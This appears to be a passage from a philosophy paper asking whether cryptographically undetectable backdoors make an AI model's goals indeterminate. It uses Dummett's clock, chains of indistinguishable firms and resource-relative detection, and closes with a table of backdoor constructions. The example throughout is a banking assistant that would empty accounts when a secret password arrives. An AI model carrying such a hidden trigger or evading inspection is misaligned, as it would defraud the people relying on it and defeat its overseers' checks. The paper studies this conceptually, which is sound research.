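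Considering families is less of a problem for a relative account of goals. Lewis also came to judge attributions of desire by how well a general scheme works for all beings of the same kind. Someone could argue that goals belong primarily to kinds of model. This would put the keyed and plain assistants in one kind only if indistinguishable models always belong to the same kind, which is the point in dispute.

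### Many steps that nobody can notice

If two things count as the same whenever nobody can tell them apart, a problem arises in a series where each thing looks the same as the next but the first and last look different. Dummett describes a clock whose minute hand jumps 6 minutes of arc (a tenth of a degree) each second, watched by someone who cannot notice a turn of less than 24 minutes of arc. The hand looks the same after three seconds as at the start, and the same after four seconds as after three, but after four seconds it has visibly moved from where it started.

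Something similar can happen with procedures that produce models. Suppose there are 2¹²⁸ + 1 firms, numbered from zero, and firm k puts a plainly visible password check into each model it makes with probability k/2¹²⁸. Given one model, no test can distinguish two neighbouring firms with an advantage above 2⁻¹²⁸. Yet firm 0 never includes the check and the last firm always does, so anyone who reads the code can tell which of those two made a model. If indistinguishable firms were no different, each firm would be no different from the next, and firm 0 would therefore be no different from the last.

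The two ends of a chain remain indistinguishable if its length is polynomial in n and one negligible bound holds for every step. The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* prove this with the same kind of chain as in the proof for the 256-bit generator. The advantage between the two ends is at most the sum of the advantages at each step. If a million steps each allow an advantage of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the advantage between the two ends is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³³. The chain of firms is exponentially long, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

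The defender might dismiss the long chain because nobody could go through it step by step. Arteche discusses a similar defence of strict finitism. Rohit Parikh added three axioms to arithmetic: zero is feasible, n + 1 is feasible whenever n is, and some enormous number, such as 2²⁰⁰, is not feasible. These axioms contradict one another, but the obvious derivation of the contradiction takes about 2²⁰⁰ steps, so one might consider it harmless. George Boolos found a derivation that takes only about 200 steps.

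The chain of firms has a shortcut of the same kind. If firms one step apart count as the same, then so do firms two steps apart, then four, and after 128 doublings the argument reaches the last firm. Each doubling may double the advantage. For models of growing size n, the theory allows a number of doublings that grows like log n, because the advantage then grows only by a polynomial factor, but it does not allow n doublings. At a fixed size, such as n = 128, the theory provides no such exact cutoff, and someone has to choose how large an advantage is worth noticing.

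Dummett examines a repair by Nelson Goodman that would work with a fixed threshold. Two positions of the clock hand count as the same only if every position that matches one also matches the other. Suppose an advantage below 1 per cent is too small to notice. By Goodman's standard, neighbouring firms still count as different, because some third firm is just within 1 per cent of one and just outside 1 per cent of the other. Dummett observes that this standard makes every physical difference count again, however poor the observer's eyesight. The same happens along the chain of firms, so the repair removes the dependence on observers that the third reading was meant to explain.

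### Whose resources count?

What an inquirer can distinguish also depends on the inquirer's resources. With a 64-bit key, a computer that tries a billion keys a second could need up to 585 years to find a backdoor, while a data centre trying 10¹⁸ a second would need at most about 18 seconds. Goldreich's survey also describes pseudorandom generators that fool observers with limited memory instead of limited time, and others that fool observers who can apply only very simple circuits. On the third reading, a model's status therefore depends on the class of inquirer, and the same model could have a settled goal for one bank and an unsettled goal for another.

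This relativity need not be a contradiction. A berry can be poisonous to dogs and harmless to birds, and nobody has to decide whether it is poisonous in itself. Likewise, the owners of the slow computer and the data centre can agree that the slow computer will not find the key in a working lifetime. According to Arteche, some strict finitists similarly defend feasibility as relative rather than vague. Using polynomial time as the standard removes the dependence on particular machines, but the answer still depends on whether the inquirer has the key.

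The reply is convincing as long as the claim is about what someone can find out. But a bank that asks whether its assistant wants to steal is asking about the assistant, not about its own computing power. If the answer depended on that computing power, the bank could make a definite threat indeterminate by selling its data centre, even though the assistant would be just as likely to empty the accounts when the password arrived.

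Practical undetectability is therefore a real, exactly defined relation between ways of producing models and the people who examine them. For sentences like K, it measures how hard it is to find out whether they are true, but it does not make their truth indeterminate. It would affect what a model wants only if what the model wants depended on how an interpreter with limited computing power would interpret it, and cryptography cannot support that claim about desire.

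### Where the difference lies in five cases

The table applies the readings to the main cases. "Unlimited intervention" means any experiment on the finished model by someone who has all its weights and unlimited computing power. For the altered circuit, the question is whether its answer at one input differs from the original's, which makes sense only once the original is specified. The last row concerns explanations that agree about the result of every possible intervention, since one experiment could eliminate a rival that disagreed. The resource-relative reading does not appear in the final column because it explains well who can know about a difference, but not whether the difference exists.

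| Case | Where the difference lies | Does unlimited intervention reveal it? | Who can know it | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | In the weights, and in the answers to triggers | Yes | Anyone who can read the weights, though only the key holder can make triggers | Epistemic |
| Fourier features | In the weights, and in a pattern across nearly all answers | Yes, by trying every key | The key holder and anyone who learns the key | Epistemic |
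| Statistically close models | In how the firm made the model and who has a key | Hardly at all, because honest models have the same kind of collisions | The firm and anyone with reliable evidence of what it did | Epistemic, but about the past |
| Circuits differing at one input | In a single answer | Yes, almost certainly | The attacker and anyone with the original, unpunctured key | Epistemic |
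| Equally good explanations | In the descriptions of the network | No | Nobody, unless a better theory of implementation favours one | Metaphysical, unless such a theory breaks the tie |
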